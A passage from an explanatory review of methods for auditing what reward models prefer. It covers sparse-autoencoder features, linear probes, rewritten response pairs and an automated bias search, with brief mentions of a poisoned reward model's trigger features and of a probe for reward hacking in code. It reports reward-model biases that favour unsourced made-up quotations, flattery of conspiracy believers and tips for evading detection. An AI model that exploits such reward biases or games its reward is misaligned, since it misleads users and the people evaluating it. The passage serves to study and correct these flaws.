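The selected features clearly matter for the trigger, but for paraphrases they did no better than random features. The team stopped paraphrasing as soon as the ranking reversed, so many of those pairs must have been close to a tie, and almost any disturbance would restore the original ranking in some of them. The method also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which is itself a disturbance. Even with random features, it reversed 4% to 17% of the correct rankings of unaltered pairs.

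Suppression also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 87.0% to about 81% for Skywork-Llama and from 83.0% to below 60% for a smaller Skywork model built on Qwen3-4B.

An alternative method learns a correction to the reward from all the SAE features at once. It fixed 81.3% of Skywork-Llama's harmlessness rankings after added remarks but only 20.5% after paraphrasing, with almost no loss on RewardBench 2. In the poisoned model, it fixed 92.0% of the rankings after added remarks. The same kind of correction learned from raw activations fixed 74.9%, so raw activations contained most of the information needed.

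### When a feature tracks something else

A feature can separate high-reward text from low-reward text without representing the quality that earned the reward. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* while looking for features of good reasoning. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed these texts.

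Nagilla and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when each forms its own tight cluster. Over all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups, compressed these into a two-dimensional map, and got 0.79. As they point out, a higher score is expected when the features were chosen because they separate the groups. They ran several controls to see what the separation meant.

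As a control, a classifier trained only on the words and short phrases in the text, without activations, separated high-reward from low-reward solutions with an AUC of about 0.84, and 0.75 on held-out texts. (AUC is the probability that a random high-reward solution gets a higher score than a random low-reward one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A classifier that used only length, whether the reasoning section had ended and whether there was a boxed final answer reached 0.70. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A ready-made SAE trained on general text didn't separate the groups. Its silhouette score was 0.012, and 0.02 using only the 50 features that differed most between the groups.

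Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, not how good the reasoning is. The controls support the warning better than they support this explanation. The text classifier still reached 0.83 after the words that signal a finished answer were removed, so it must have used other differences in vocabulary, some of which may reflect better reasoning. The 0.70 also has an uncertainty of 0.20. A safer conclusion is that there is no evidence the SAE found anything a word count would miss.

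This experiment didn't use a reward model, but auditors of reward models run the same risk. SAFER and SparseRM, for example, chose features by comparing preferred with rejected responses, which differ in many ways.

Formatting is another common confound. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares a small language model's SAE features on prompts that resemble tests and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Most of the features with the largest differences represented formatting. One of the features did not consistently track whether a prompt resembled a test, although its average activity was higher on test-like prompts (23.1) than on the others (15.9). Its activity was below 3 on every set of prompts made from benchmark questions, test-like or not, and 46.6 on a set of casual prompts that resembled ordinary use.

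### One probe, three scores

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) begins with an auditor who wants to know whether a language model encodes gender. She trains a linear probe on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and gets an AUC of 1.0. The AUC falls to 0.70 on a realistic collection in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and to 0.55 on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions. Depending on the dataset, she could conclude that the same model encodes gender perfectly, moderately or not at all.

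Hai and Li explain the difference with a simple model. A fraction $\alpha$ of the texts carry a marker of their group, and the rest carry no information about it. The marked texts form two clusters whose centres are a distance $s$ apart, in units of the spread within a cluster. The best possible AUC is then

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2 P_{\text{both}} + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{one}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2,$$

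where $P_{\text{both}} = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, $P_{\text{one}} = \Phi(s/\sqrt{8})$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover the possible draws of one text from each group. Both are marked with probability $\alpha^2$, exactly one is marked with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise neither is, so the probe can only guess. When the clusters are far apart, both values of $\Phi$ are close to 1 and the formula simplifies to

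$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}.$$

With 30% of texts marked, this gives 0.755, however clearly the model encodes the attribute.

They tested the formula on six language models with markers of gender, race, religion and age. When every text was marked, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000, although the estimated separation $s$ ranged from about 8 to 40. A perfect score on edited pairs therefore can't show which model encodes an attribute more strongly. With 300 texts and 30% marked, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the ceiling because so few texts aren't enough to train the best possible probe.

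Sample size explains the auditor's last result. On 100 sentences, 50 from each group, the AUC of a probe with no information varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, so a score of 0.55 could be chance. The formula also predicts 0.55 for a model that encodes gender perfectly when only 5 of the 100 sentences mention it. To have an 80% chance of telling these cases apart at the 5% significance level, she would need about 870 test sentences, and more if her probe is imperfect. Hai and Li therefore recommend reporting such a result as underpowered, not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

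Repeating the test on the same texts doesn't solve this. Hai and Li ran cross-validation five times on pure noise, using a different random split each time. Treating the five results as independent gave false alarms 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A linear probe is also limited when an attribute varies along a curved surface in activation space, because it measures the straight-line distance between two groups, not the distance along the surface. On a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, the straight-line distance is at most $2/\sqrt{\kappa}$, so the AUC stops rising even if the groups are farther apart along the surface. Hai and Li confirmed this on artificial spheres but could estimate curvature only roughly in real language models.

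None of these tests used a reward model, but the arithmetic applies to any search for features that separate preferred from rejected responses. In the data behind FsfairX's strong preference for bold text, only 2.4% of preferred responses and 1.7% of rejected ones contain any. Even a feature that detected bold text perfectly would separate the two groups with an AUC of only 0.5035, so an auditor who ranked features by how well they separate the groups would put it near the bottom. Ranking features by their effect on the reward, as Riggs and Brinkmann did, avoids this problem.

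### Do SAE features beat plain probes?

For an attribute that somebody can name, an SAE should be compared with a probe trained directly on the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B, with some checks on Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them.

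Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on new test data. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Adding SAE probes also gave no average gain when data were scarce or one class was rare. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in these conditions, since a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw coordinates. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes when the training data were mislabelled, and often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

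A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. It was active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The automatic labels could also be misleading. GPT-4o described one feature as representing names of researchers and scientific authors, although it detected Italian places almost perfectly.

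Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When SAE probes could use every token of a text and ordinary probes only the last one, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't include a baseline that learns this, so a weak baseline may explain some of the large gap it reports between SAE features and raw activations.

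One SAE feature distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops. This helped expose a spurious shortcut, since the AI-written samples in that dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often didn't. But the researchers reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

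Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Results like this led their team to give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the negative results all concern concepts specified in advance. They argue that SAEs are better suited to listing concepts nobody had thought of. In one of their examples, researchers used SAE features to find which topics and phrasings predict whether readers click on a headline. The reply is convincing about what the earlier tests measured, and Riggs and Brinkmann's discoveries are consistent with it. But Peng and colleagues mention auditing mainly as a promising use and don't show that an SAE finds more biases than other discovery methods.

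Discovery also requires the dictionary to contain the right feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. A reward model's preference for something unusual, like an assistant thanking itself, might therefore have no feature of its own.

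Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs trained on real language models with versions whose important parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. High scores on these measures therefore don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, though the directions may still be meaningful. In one restricted version, each direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it could still have an overlap of 0.6 with a meaningful direction.

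Plain probes also do better than SAEs in artificial tests. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), another benchmark with known features, plain probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A plain probe is therefore the better first choice for an attribute that an auditor can already name.

### Checks before relying on a signal

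A signal that predicts an attribute accurately may play no part in the reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat predicting an attribute and affecting the model's output as separate claims that need separate tests. Ablation is the usual test of whether the model uses a feature, and they recommend leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place when running it. This can greatly change the measured effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), only 26% of the signal from a probe for reward hacking in code survived reconstruction by an SAE. Ablating the 50 most relevant features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the real ones.

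An ablation also needs a comparison with random features that change the activation by a similar amount. Without one, the 35.4% of rankings corrected after paraphrasing would have looked like evidence for the 200 selected features. A null result is ambiguous too, because another part of the model may perform the same function when one feature is removed.

Even a large effect can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe edits that change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. A small example shows how this can happen at a reward head. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the attribute changes only the first, the second is always zero, and the head is $w = (0, 1)$. The reward is then always zero, so the model ignores the attribute. A probe along $p = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ still detects the attribute perfectly. Projecting it out of an activation $h = (a, 0)$ gives

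$$r_{\text{null}} = 0 - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p) = -\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = -\frac{a}{2}.$$

The edit creates a penalty, so an auditor who saw scores fall might wrongly conclude that the model had been rewarding the attribute. A difference-of-means probe avoids this mistake because it would point along $(1, 0)$, and removing that direction would leave the reward unchanged.

Held-out data should differ from the training data in the ways that matter for the audit. A hedging probe, for example, should be tested on new expressions of doubt, preferably from a different writer and in a different kind of text. New questions that repeat the same stock phrase are a weak test. Both versions of an edited pair should go into the same part of the split, since otherwise a classifier can do well or badly by recognising the other version. An auditor who selects features on one set of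 texts should measure how well they separate the classes on another.

Control attributes show whether a signal is specific to the property it is meant to detect. Hai and Li trained gender probes on sentences with explicit gender markers, then applied them to sentences about occupations that mentioned no gender. The probes separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87, so they detected more than the markers. An auditor of a reward model could apply a hedging probe to confident answers that are short, polite or wrong to check whether it also responds to those properties. Two other controls take almost no extra work. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels shows how much separation feature selection produces on its own, and comparing the results with those of a classifier that uses only the text shows whether the activations add any information.

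Finally, the auditor can edit the text, adding or removing the attribute while changing as little else as possible, and record both the signal and the reward. If the signal doesn't change, its label is probably wrong, or at least too broad. If the signal changes but the reward doesn't, the model represents the attribute without rewarding it in that context. A consistent change in both is good evidence that the reward model has the preference, though the edit may have changed something else that the model rewards.

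## How do edited pairs of responses measure what a reward model prefers?

Suppose an auditor can only submit text and read scores, and wants to know whether a reward model gives responses higher scores for being long. Comparing the average reward of long and short responses in a dataset doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long responses may also contain more facts, more headings and more careful writing. A larger dataset from the same source has the same problem.

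The error can even reverse the sign of a measured preference. In Fein and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Llama's reward rose with response length across RewardBench 2, but padding maths solutions lowered it.

### The effect estimate

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat this as a question about cause and effect: how much would the reward change, on average, if a response gained the attribute and stayed the same in every other way? To estimate this, an auditor collects $n$ counterfactual pairs. Each has a prompt $x_i$, a version $y_i^{+}$ with the attribute and a version $y_i^{-}$ without it. The estimate is the average difference in reward:

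$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

Both versions answer the same prompt, so their scores can be compared. The average covers many prompts because an attribute may raise the reward in one context and lower it in another. An auditor can also count how often the version with the attribute scores higher, as in the tests of bold text described earlier.

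Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, with their scores from ArmoRM. GPT-4o had rewritten each short answer to be longer and each long answer to be shorter, with instructions to change nothing else. These are the first four pairs, with scores multiplied by 1,000:

| Answer about | Shorter version | Longer version | Difference |
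|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games | 116.72 | 154.62 | +37.90 |
| Solid-state drives | 133.85 | 173.54 | +39.69 |
| Cricket and baseball | 132.59 | 140.19 | +7.60 |
| Aluminium foil | 78.61 | 95.43 | +16.82 |

The longer version wins all four times, and the effect estimate is the average of the last column, 25.50. ArmoRM seems to prefer length.

### Rewriting twice

The original answer about shooter games is carelessly written and has no capital letters. GPT-4o's longer version is tidy prose, so the difference of 37.90 includes any amount ArmoRM adds for tidiness. Telling the rewriting model to change nothing else doesn't prevent this. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors no matter which attribute they asked it to change.

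Their solution is to compare two rewrites and leave the original out:

1. Ask the model to reverse the attribute in the original response, for example by making a short answer long.
2. Ask it to reverse the attribute again in the result, making the long answer short.
3. Score both rewrites, subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and average over all responses.

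For the same four answers, this gives:

| Answer about | Shorter rewrite | Longer rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games | 147.36 | 154.62 | +7.26 |
| Solid-state drives | 163.27 | 173.54 | +10.27 |
| Cricket and baseball | 132.59 | 125.11 | −7.48 |
| Aluminium foil | 104.11 | 95.43 | −8.68 |

The estimate falls from 25.50 to 0.34, and the longer version now scores higher only twice. Over all eight printed answers, the estimate falls from 18.8 to 2.0. Eight answers are too few to show whether ArmoRM prefers length, but the rewriting caused most of the apparent preference in them.

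To see why the errors cancel, split the reward into two parts. Let $a(w)$ be the part that depends on the attribute ($w$ is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not) and on everything the rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. Let $b(\xi)$ be the part that depends on the things the rewriting model changes without being asked, $\xi$, such as spelling. Each rewrite replaces the original $\xi$ with a new one, $\tilde\xi$. Comparing a rewrite that has the attribute with an original that lacks it gives, on average,

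$$a(1) - a(0) + \mathbb{E}[b(\tilde\xi)] - b(\xi),$$

and the last two terms are the value of the tidying. Comparing two rewrites gives

$$a(1) + \mathbb{E}[b(\tilde\xi)] - a(0) - \mathbb{E}[b(\tilde\xi)] = a(1) - a(0),$$

which is the effect the auditor wants.

This argument assumes that the unrequested changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that they change the reward by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, but they don't claim that the conditions always hold.

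The first assumption can fail. In one of their sentiment examples, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do for people into a list of what it can't. ArmoRM's score (again multiplied by 1,000) fell from 106.77 to 38.69, then returned to 108.96 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The negative version is probably also wrong, and rewriting twice can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of sentiment because the error appears only when the text is made negative. Length could have a similar problem if a model adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one.

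### Does the correction work?

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. One review scored −7.6 with its errors and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect. As the share of misspelled words increased, the simple comparison of groups and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

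In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier while making long reviews in the data increasingly positive. This effect should also be about zero. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed steady, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly. These tests show that the method avoids detecting preferences that don't exist. They are weaker evidence that it measures real preferences accurately, since nobody knows the true size of those.

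On actual reward models, comparing groups gave much larger estimates of length's effect than rewriting twice. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length biases may be mainly an artefact of comparing groups. This fits the results for the newer models in Fein and colleagues' maths test, but not those for DeBERTa, which strongly favoured padded solutions. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to use routinely.

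Other researchers try to prevent errors in the rewriting or catch them afterwards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model first find the phrases that show the behaviour in question, then edit around those phrases. Two language models judged the edits and gave them average scores of 9.2 to 9.6 out of 10, compared with 8.0 to 9.4 for edits made without this step. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to judge each edit and a third to correct any failure once, and discards edits that fail again. The remaining pairs may come from prompts where the attribute is easy to change.

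An edit can make its intended change and still change something else. In one case, He and colleagues edited a response to the question of why cattle can fly so that it would answer the question before giving context. The original response said confusingly that cattle have wings but can't fly naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the reward from 0.30 to 3.03. The response became more direct, but it also gained a clear correct answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses language-model rewrites to train reward models, describes perfect counterfactual text as intractable.

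### Comparing the effect with human preferences

An effect estimate shows what a reward model prefers, but not whether people agree. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double rewrite to make 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

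The reward models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and longer responses 60.1% of the time, the two preferences that the team highlights. People liked the structured versions about as much as the models did, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. An auditor who ranked attributes by effect size alone would put structure near the top, although it was the most defensible of the five preferences.

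Reward models and people preferred the flatteringly agreeable version at similar rates, but they disagreed on around 40% of individual pairs. Comparing only the overall rates would miss this disagreement. Some of it must be noise, because the judgments of three people aren't reliable when the choice is close.

The same kind of edit can also help correct reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added the unwanted attribute to rejected responses and trained the models further on the resulting pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But when the attribute was agreeing with the user, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Even before this training, the models had chosen the agreeable version less often than people did.

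### Fifteen attributes fixed in advance

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses edits to explain individual rankings. The method starts with a pair of responses that the reward model has already ranked and a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in each response, then rewrites the text around them to make the winning response worse on that attribute and the losing response better.

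An edit is called a counterfactual if it reverses the ranking and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's flip rate is the share of rankings that its edits reverse, which indicates how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of cases, compared with 22% for random rewrites.

The edits can show that two models make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, two DeBERTa reward models both preferred a response that declined to look up the owner of a phone number. The first reversed its choice after edits to five attributes, including assertiveness and appropriateness. The second reversed its choice only when the edit concerned private information or how informative the response was. This difference is consistent with their training, since only the second model was trained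 on harmlessness data.

However, flip rates are a poor measure of how strong a preference is, because whether an edit reverses a ranking depends on how close the ranking was as well as on the size of the edit. GPT-4o is also instructed to write a response that is better or worse overall, so quality changes along with the attribute. A high flip rate for clarity may therefore mean only that the reward model gives bad answers lower scores.

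He and colleagues tested the preset list on three other reward models. GPT-4o chose three of the 15 attributes to explain each ranking, and another model added the attribute to the losing response and removed it from the winner. Both edits moved the reward as predicted only 19% to 23% of the time. This rose to between 35% and 38% when GPT-4o wrote explanations in its own words, and to between 38% and 48% with their trained explainer. Part of the difference probably arises because a bare word like "complexity" doesn't specify whether the model rewards more or less of it.

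A fixed list is suited to confirmation, not discovery, and later searches propose their own attributes instead. But reading the edits can still turn up something unexpected. When GPT-4o made responses less appropriate, it often changed "What do you mean?" to "What the hell do you mean?", and some rewards went up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models:

| Reward model | "The hell" version wins |
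|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 75% |
| DeBERTa, second version | 56% |
| DeBERTa, first version | 51% |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 15% |

These pairs are much cleaner than most because they differ mainly in two words. Only the Pythia model consistently preferred the rude version. The two larger models usually preferred the polite version. With 110 pairs, 56% is within the range of chance.

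### Demographic cues

An auditor can also keep the response fixed and edit the text around it. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical responses. They trained a reward model from Llama 2 on legal advice from Reddit, and it preferred the "woman" version about 90% of the time. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." about 79% of the time.

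The effect appeared in all seven model architectures tested. However, the averages include comparisons with a response that had no such statement, and the Llama 2 model almost always ranked that response lower. Part of the effect is therefore a preference for any personal statement.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, put the cue in the prompt, where it is more likely to occur in practice. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person is black or white, or female or male, and kept those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response under both versions. The table shows how much higher the same response scored under the white or male prompt:

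| | All responses | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The white prompt gave the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%. Kumar and colleagues found a preference in the opposite direction, but the two studies used different models and data and placed the cue differently, so they don't support any general claim about which group reward models favour.

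The average shift of about 0.24 also matters less than it seems. Scores for different prompts can differ by an arbitrary constant, and GRPO training compares only responses to the same prompt. The shift would cause problems if someone compared scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response below a fixed reward.

The difference between the last two columns is more troubling, because no constant can produce it. Each response scores relatively higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender (half the difference between the columns). The reward model therefore favours content tailored to the user's race or gender, even though the requests don't call for tailoring and the responses contain none of the demographic words that the team's rules would swap.

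*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that in tests like this, changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and a model may react to any change in wording. The paper therefore compares the effect of a cue with the effect of harmless rewording. Demir and colleagues compare only demographic wordings. Ignoring direction, the average change in their test was 0.508 for race and 0.437 for gender, about twice the net shift, so much of the movement doesn't consistently favour either group. Random sensitivity to wording wouldn't explain why one group's prompt wins about 70% of the time, but it could explain some of the variation between prompts.

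Demir and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter chatbot on these rewards with GRPO. Its answers became more helpful, but according to three language-model judges, its advice, tone and assumptions about the user's ability depended more on race and gender than before. It also made more unrequested remarks about race and gender. The team's best correction swaps the demographic words, scores the responses written for both groups under the same prompt, and penalises any gap in average reward. With this correction, the differences still grew, but more slowly.

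## What has open-ended search through examples found?

Edited pairs can only measure an attribute that somebody has already named, but Wang and colleagues used them in a search for new ones. A language model proposes attributes, edited pairs show which ones raise the reward model's score but lower a judge's rating, and the language model then writes variations on the most successful. The search confirmed ten biases in Skywork-Llama, few of which anyone would have thought to test for.

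### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote one-line descriptions of 20 topics, such as high-school maths problems, questions about the assistant's consciousness, and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. They used a language model to turn each description into a set of user prompts. The search then runs separately on each topic:

1. Six chatbots, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, write responses to the prompts, and the reward model scores them.
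2. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 attributes.
3. A rewriting model adds each attribute to responses to 16 prompts (32 in later rounds), changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the search drops the attributes with the worst effect on the reward.
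4. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between the two versions, and the search drops the attributes that the judge likes most.
5. The search keeps the 16 attributes that best combine a large effect on the reward with a low win rate from the judge.
6. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and these join the survivors for another round from step 3.

After five rounds, ten attributes are left. By then the search has tested 320 per topic, the original 64 and four more batches of 64.

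A language model that is asked why some answers score well tends to name virtues, such as clarity. In step 2, Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the scores before showing them to the language model and asked what the low-scoring responses had in common. The language model then named faults in responses that the reward model had actually scored highly.

Step 5 uses a Pareto frontier to choose which 16 attributes to keep. An attribute is on the frontier if no other attribute has both a larger effect on the reward and a lower win rate from the judge. The search takes attributes from the frontier first, then from those that would form the frontier if the first group were removed, and so on. This keeps some attributes that raise the reward a lot but have only a slightly low win rate, and some that raise the reward slightly but have a very low win rate.

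The measurement in step 3 compares the original response with a single rewrite, so it lacks the double-rewrite correction that Reber and colleagues recommend, though the instructions tell the rewriting model to leave mistakes and harmful content unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tested the final candidates with three rewriting models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), using about 250 pairs from each. A candidate passed only if the effect was significant at the 1% level for at least two of the three models, after correcting for the number of candidates. This protects against biases specific to one rewriting model, but all three could still share a bias that affects the results.

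GPT-5-mini rated at least 95% of each rewriting model's edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended attribute, though it had written some of those edits itself. Another language model, given only an original and its rewrite, could usually identify the added attribute. But when two rewriting models added the same attribute to the same response, the resulting changes in reward had a correlation of only 0.51 to 0.53. The effect on any one response therefore depends heavily on the exact wording of the edit, and only averages across responses are informative.

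### Ten biases in Skywork-Llama

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriting models.

| Topic | Attribute added | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | A short quotation from a named official, with no source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The assistant's consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
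| The assistant's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously from conversations | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | An opening that promises objective analysis | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
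| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting it to the police or the platform | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
| Unethical behaviour | A list of mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

These effects are sizeable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 1.2 corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2.8 corresponds to 94%. Several of the attributes would also do harm in a chatbot, such as making up a quotation from an official or congratulating someone on their vigilance about chemtrails.

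The evidence for the last few rows is weaker than for the others. With one of the three rewriting models, encouraging the user to gather evidence slightly lowered the reward, and with another, the judge preferred the version that included this encouragement. Some prompts in the test for unethical behaviour are also odd. Of the five that Wang and colleagues print, one is about whether public libraries offer free film streaming and another is about how to stream legally on public Wi-Fi. Some of the rewrites must therefore add a checklist for reporting a crime to a conversation in which nobody has proposed committing one.

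A more general problem is the quality of the original responses. Wang and colleagues print 15 randomly chosen pairs, three for each of five attributes, and in ten of the originals the chatbot declines to answer or says it lacks the information. One reads, in full, "I can't help with that." The rewrite adds advice to see a mental health professional, which makes the response several times longer. The reward model may give higher scores to the advice, or to any refusal that says a little more than the minimum. The rewriting model is instructed to keep the length approximately the same, but that is impossible when it adds a sentence to a five-word response. Better original responses, from stronger chatbots, would help separate these explanations.

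One of the seven candidates that failed was ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" This raised the reward by 0.88 to 0.96 with all three rewriting models, one of the most consistent effects in the study. It failed because the judge chose each version half the time, so it isn't a bias by Wang and colleagues' definition. But a developer would probably still want to know about it, because a chatbot could easily add the phrase to every answer without making any of them better. Some features in the reward model SARM suggested that it might also favor friendly sign-offs, and this result is direct evidence of such a preference in a different reward model.

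Another failure shows why an auditor needs more than one rewriting model. For TikTok ideas, adding long, multi-sentence bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but by 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two rewriting models made them. An auditor who had used GPT-5-mini alone would have reported this as the reward model's largest bias.

### Triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces is the strangest of the ten and the one that the judge most clearly rejects. It is also the best evidence for running a search over several rounds. None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so a language model that only compared high-scoring with low-scoring responses would have had no basis for proposing them. Wang and colleagues traced the attribute back through earlier rounds to a chance typo, which selection then developed into triple spaces. An attribute that raises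 the reward but that the judge rejects sits on the Pareto frontier, so the search keeps it and generates four new variations of it.

They then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. It was clearly positive in 11, clearly negative in 7 and close to zero in the other 2. These are the extremes:

| Topic | Change in reward from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
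| The assistant's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Odd but harmless requests | +1.43 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short explanations of science | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

Averaged over the 20 topics, the effect is only about +0.07, because Skywork-Llama rewards triple spaces in some kinds of conversation and penalises them in others. An auditor who tested the attribute on a broad mixture of prompts would probably have concluded that it had no notable effect.

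Nobody knows why extra spaces raise the score on some topics and lower it on others. One guess is that chatbots tend to answer questions about politics, conspiracies and their own consciousness with stock disclaimers, and extra spaces make these look less like the disclaimers that the reward model learned to score low. Emails and code contain no such disclaimers, so the spaces would only lower their score. Comparing how extra spaces affect disclaimers and real answers on the same topic would test this.

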